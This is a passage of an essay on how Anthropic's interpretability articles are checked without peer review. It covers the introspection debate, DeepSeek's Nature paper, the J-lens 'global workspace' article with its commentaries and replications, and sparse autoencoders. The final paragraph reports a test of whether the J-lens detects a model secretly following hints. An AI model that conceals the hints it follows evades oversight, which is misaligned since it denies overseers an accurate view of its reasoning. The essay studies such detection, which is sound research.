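Reviewers would probably have asked for more prompts, since Lindsey listed the lack of them as a limitation, and perhaps for a test on an open model. They could plausibly have asked for Singh and colleagues' prompt-only trials, which are easy to run and bear directly on the anomaly explanation that Lindsey had raised. They could also have asked for the question about a different model, an equally easy extension of his check for a bias towards yes. Hahami and colleagues' main control was already in the article, and Claude had passed it. Reviewers would have been much less likely to demand Ferrara's full set of controls. Ferrara knew of no earlier study that had combined them, and managed to match the random disturbances to the real ones properly in only one model.

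These requests might not have stopped publication, since large open models also show the basic effect. They would more likely have led to the narrower claim that models sometimes detect a disturbance in their activations and less often identify it. Even that is uncertain, because conference decisions vary so much between committees.

The Thread's defenders can also say that Lindsey received independent criticism. Eight outsiders commented on drafts, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Harvey Lederman, who later co-wrote one of the more sceptical follow-ups. Lindsey later added a control experiment inspired by Derek Shiller. Hahami and colleagues' study appeared in December 2025, about as quickly as conference reviewers usually report, and anyone could read it. Still, the prompt-only trials came seven months after the original article, and only Anthropic can run them on Claude Opus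 4.1. The follow-ups can be wrong too, and Lederman and Mahowald revised their paper after deciding that their first analysis of the question about a different model was incomplete.

### A separate literature

Academics had been studying the internals of language models for years before the Thread began. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who come from this tradition, described how a second community had formed alongside it under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They identified four uses of the term: research that makes causal claims about a model (the strict technical sense), any study of a model's internals, the work of one particular community, and the whole field. They argued that the confusion over the term comes from a deep divide between the two communities.

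Self-publication can widen the divide. A conference might assign a paper to a reviewer from the older tradition, who would point out earlier work it had missed. Authors on the Thread choose who reads their drafts. When the Latent Space host asked whether everyone starts with Olah's blog, Ameisen agreed and recommended Distill next, then the Thread. Ameisen also noted that many other groups now publish. Newcomers who follow that route may learn an academic idea from Anthropic's account of it and later cite Anthropic. This hurts academics more than company researchers, because academics' jobs and grants depend on credit.

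A company's article can also influence what other researchers study. Ferrara observed that at least five groups had followed up the introspection article within months, citing Lindsey but not each other. The missing citations aren't evidence that the groups ignored one another, because they were working at nearly the same time.

The articles do not simply ignore academics. In *Biology*, Lindsey and colleagues reviewed earlier research for each case study and acknowledged that others had already explored similar ways of tracing influence through a model. They described their interface for exploring the graphs as one of their most important contributions beyond that work. The article also discusses a proposal by Yaniv Nikankin's group that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", and Nikankin was among the people who read a draft.

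Academics have also changed how the field understands the introspection result. Mahowald is in a linguistics department, and Singh and colleagues drew their objections from decades of research on how people misjudge their own minds. Lindsey gave them feedback on the paper. The 2026 programme of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists both *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and *Latent Introspection*, so some of this literature is now appearing at the usual venues. But Anthropic had already supplied the debate's central experiment and vocabulary. Singh and colleagues objected to the vocabulary, arguing that a phrase like "introspective awareness" encourages a stronger reading than the results justify.

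### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

Critics can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that did submit to review. In September 2025, *Nature* published its paper on the reasoning model R1, together with the reviewers' reports. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data it used, and added information about safety. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, called this "a very welcome precedent" and argued that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. Another, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek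 had "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its methods.

Review did not settle every question about the paper. A critic still objected to possible contamination of the training data and limited safety tests, and questioned the review process, in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature website. Review also did not delay the original claims, because DeepSeek had released a preprint and made R1 available for anyone to download in January 2025, eight months before the *Nature* paper.

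The order of events weakens one argument for staying outside review, because a company can publish immediately and submit the work to a journal later. The changes in wording are also close to what Hoel and Singh and colleagues wanted from Anthropic. A reviewer could ask for the same changes to a Thread article without needing Anthropic to release Claude's parameters.

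## How the articles are checked, and what the checks have found

The team has printed outside comments on its work since at least *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which it trained very small networks to show how a network can store more features than it has neurons. Researchers who had already discussed the early results with the team wrote the comments at the end of the article, and several had rerun the experiments. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reproduced many of the plots and reported that some looked quite different with another activation function, the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the experiments in two sections and solved the smallest case exactly. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI got similar plots with little trouble.

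Few conference papers get a check this direct, because reviewers seldom rerun experiments. This check was also unusually easy, because anyone could train these networks from scratch, which is impossible with Claude.

### The workspace article

The team made its most thorough use of outside commentary with the July 2026 article that introduced the J-lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Its central idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and happens in separate, specialised systems. A small selection of information enters a shared workspace that many systems can use, and people can then talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues argued that something in Claude plays a similar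 role to this workspace.

They began with what the model could put into words. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. If h(l, t) is this list at layer l and position t, the J-lens for that layer is a matrix of the average effects of small changes:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers 1,000 texts, every position t in each text, and every position t′ at or after t. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J(l) and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every word or word fragment the model might produce, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(l) and works less well in early layers.

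J-space is the team's name for the states that a small number of these word directions can combine to form. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity, but changing it had large effects. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. But a larger set of such swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, according to *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

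Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. They also acknowledged that a transformer lacks the brain's feedback loops and clearly separate processors.

### The invited commentaries

Anthropic published three commentaries with the article, under the title *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory, wrote the first. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey in May and June, while the team was revising the article. In their first draft, they objected that the team had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. The estimated capacity of about 25 concepts also looked high to them, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory.

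The team ran further analyses before publication, which Dehaene and Naccache discussed in italics. When a prompt was ambiguous, early layers represented the ambiguity and later ones quickly settled on a single reading. The 25 or so active words expressed only about six distinct ideas. The team also adapted a standard experiment on conscious control. They hinted at a country, such as France, and told Claude to name a different one. After they removed the hinted country from the early J-space layers, Claude mistakenly named it about five times as often, though it could still name the country when asked.

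Good referee reports lead to changes like these. Dehaene and Naccache still thought it unclear whether the capacity limits resembled those in humans. They also called the finding a landmark, and they had reason to welcome it because it supports their own theory. Dehaene disclosed that Claude Opus 4.8 had helped with the first draft of the commentary.

Butlin and colleagues, most of whom study AI consciousness at the non-profit Eleos AI Research, were more sceptical. They thought the team had strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning, but were not sure that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. A workspace in the theory's full sense must also send the same information to many specialised modules, and the team had not shown that Claude has such modules. Butlin and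 colleagues pointed out that the J-lens picks out directions with large effects, so it may be unsurprising that they influence many parts of the model. Even so, they did not object to the term "global workspace".

Neel Nanda divided the article into four claims. He accepted that the model has a "cognitive space" where it stores intermediate results, and that the J-lens is better than the logit lens at finding it. He was "somewhat persuaded" that the J-lens is useful in practice, mainly for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour that investigators then have to test. He declined to judge whether the space is analogous to a global workspace, which he considered the least interesting claim.

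Nanda also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he was supervising.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding English concepts behind foreign text, and the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
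| Swapping the hidden step in a factual question | Some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better |
| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Failed |
| Distinct bands of layers | Four or five, less clean than in Claude |

Nanda described this as a replication of the core claims, but some of the evidence he found most convincing in Claude did not replicate in Qwen. Swapping "France" for another country might change the answer only because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar. Nanda rejected this explanation for Claude because swapping the hidden step worked better than swapping the answer, but in Qwen it did not. The results that failed to replicate also included rhyme planning and arithmetic. He suggested that the factual questions were too easy, and that the other failures came from experimental mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities. These explanations are plausible,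 but some of the best evidence still comes only from Claude, which outsiders cannot examine.

### Hoel's technical objections

Hoel, who had complained about the way Anthropic publishes, also argued that the method made the result almost inevitable. The J-lens measures how strongly a state disposes the model to say something, and consciousness researchers also rely on reports to tell what people are conscious of. If a theory equates consciousness with reportable information, Hoel argued, no experiment can prove it wrong, because the prediction and the evidence come from the same source. He noted that, by the team's own account, even the simpler logit lens captured "much of the workspace-like structure". He was equally unimpressed by the analysis of ambiguous prompts, since a model that commits to one interpretation will show a change when it does.

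This is a strong objection to using the article as evidence that Claude is conscious, but a weaker one to the claim about how Claude works. The definition of the J-lens didn't guarantee that swapping "Spanish" for "French" would produce Victor Hugo, or that Claude would keep writing in Spanish.

Hoel also criticized how the boundary of the workspace was drawn. Gurnee and colleagues divided Claude's layers into an early group, a middle group that forms the workspace and a final group that prepares the next word. They left the final group out of the workspace because its J-lens readings mostly match the output, and admitted that this judgement was "somewhat post-hoc". Their main figure for the division compares how J-lens directions are arranged in every pair of layers. Layers with similar arrangements appear as a square block, and the figure shows three clear blocks for Claude Sonnet 4.5.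 But the team noted that the transition was more gradual in some models, and that plotting only a sample of layers made it look sharper than it was. When someone at the AI company Prime Intellect ran Anthropic's code on open-weight models, the three sharp blocks did not appear. Hoel cautioned that this was an early result and not an exact replication.

### Later tests

Later studies mostly support Hoel about the blocks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images as well as text, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a broad distinction between early and late layers. The number of blocks also depends on the method used to measure them. In the Qwen model that Nanda used, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports two or three blocks with the R-lens, compared with four or five with the J-lens.

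The R-lens is a modified J-lens that treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as fixed when tracing effects backwards, so fewer errors build up. Gurnee and colleagues had found J-lens readings in roughly the first third of the layers noisy and largely uninterpretable, and concluded that coherent content emerges only later. With the R-lens, researchers could often read those layers. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did, so the R-lens was finding directions that affected the models' answers. The J-lens itself therefore accounted for at least part of the workspace's early boundary, although the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models.

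The R-lens probably grew out of Nanda's replication. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* collects the fitted lenses and is a companion to files Blank had posted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey later built the R-lens correction into the J++ lens, which also beat the R-lens in their tests.

Wang and Reid (2026), researchers at Fin AI, offered more support for the workspace claim in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They ran eleven families of experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and on two looped models, which pass information through the same layers several times. Gurnee and colleagues had wondered whether a transformer's many layers could stand in for the brain's feedback loops, and looped models have something closer to real loops. Wang and Reid found workspace-like representations in all three models, but could not always use them in the same way. One looped model, Huginn, named concepts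 it had computed itself 98% of the time, but named none of the concepts the researchers injected in 97 attempts. Wang and Reid also warned that the results depend heavily on method. In one experiment, removing a single direction seemed to have no effect, but removing ten did.

One replication failed outright. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small GPT-2 models from 2019. The J-lens was worse at predicting the next word in all 11 layers of one model and 22 of 23 layers of the other. It was also worse at predicting words further ahead, which should have been its strength. More data and different settings did not change the outcome. The larger model has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, so the failure gives little reason to doubt the results on Claude, but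 it suggests that the method may not work on every language model.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the lens favours. For a direction v, they showed that

size of J·v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average strength of the direction's effect on the final state. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how steady the effect is across later positions and how consistent it is across texts. The lens favours directions with strong, steady and consistent effects. None of the three factors depends on how much the model's activity varies along v, which may explain why the J-space accounts for so little of the variation. The result also supports Butlin and colleagues' doubt, because a method that selects consistent effects will tend to find representations that look widely shared. Ostrow and colleagues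 were agnostic about whether the J-space is a global workspace.

### Compared with peer review

| | Conference review | The workspace article |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the critics? | The organisers | The authors |
| Do readers know who they are? | Usually not | Yes |
| Can readers see the reports? | At some conferences, such as ICLR | Yes |
| When do the critics see the work? | After submission | While the authors were still revising it |
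| Did anyone rerun the experiments? | Rarely | Yes, on another model |
| Can anyone outside stop publication or insist on a new title? | Yes, the chairs can make acceptance conditional | No |

On most of these points, readers of the workspace article got more than conference review usually gives them. They could see who had doubts and why, and three groups of specialists wrote far more than most referees do. Nanda also reposted his commentary, as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, on a discussion forum where anyone could reply to him.

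The main weakness was the choice of critics. Dehaene and Naccache were assessing support for their own theory, and Nanda had co-written the Thread's first article. Butlin and colleagues had the least obvious stake and were the most doubtful about the workspace. Hoel, who rejected the whole approach, was not invited to comment. An editor would have been freer to invite a known opponent of workspace theory.

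The title states as fact that these representations "form a global workspace". Of the three commentaries, only Dehaene and Naccache's comes close to endorsing that. An editor with a veto might have asked for a narrower title, much as *Nature*'s reviewers had DeepSeek change its wording. But this was far from certain, because even Butlin and colleagues accepted the term.

### Sparse autoencoders, with and without review

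Two papers from autumn 2023 show that formal review can make little difference to whether a method is adopted. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on the Thread in October, used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of a one-layer transformer into features. Weeks earlier, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which proposed much the same technique and tested it on small open-weight models. ICLR accepted that paper for 2024 after peer review.

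Both groups showed that the features were easier to interpret than individual neurons. Neither tested whether the features beat simpler methods at a practical safety task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did, and reported in March 2025 that classifiers using sparse autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The gap was clearest on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. The team then gave this line of research lower priority.

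Anthropic's team had recognised part of the problem in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), where it acknowledged that its autoencoders' training objective was only a proxy for what it cared about. But in 2023 the company had suggested that the main remaining obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science, which now looks too optimistic. Neither ICLR's acceptance nor Anthropic's caveats could replace a comparison with a simple alternative, which took about 17 months to appear and was posted on a forum without peer review.

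A reader who commented on Nanda's repost ran a small, preregistered test of whether the J-lens could detect when a model was secretly following hints. The J-lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based only on which words appeared in the text. The lead was too small to meet the standard the reader had set beforehand.
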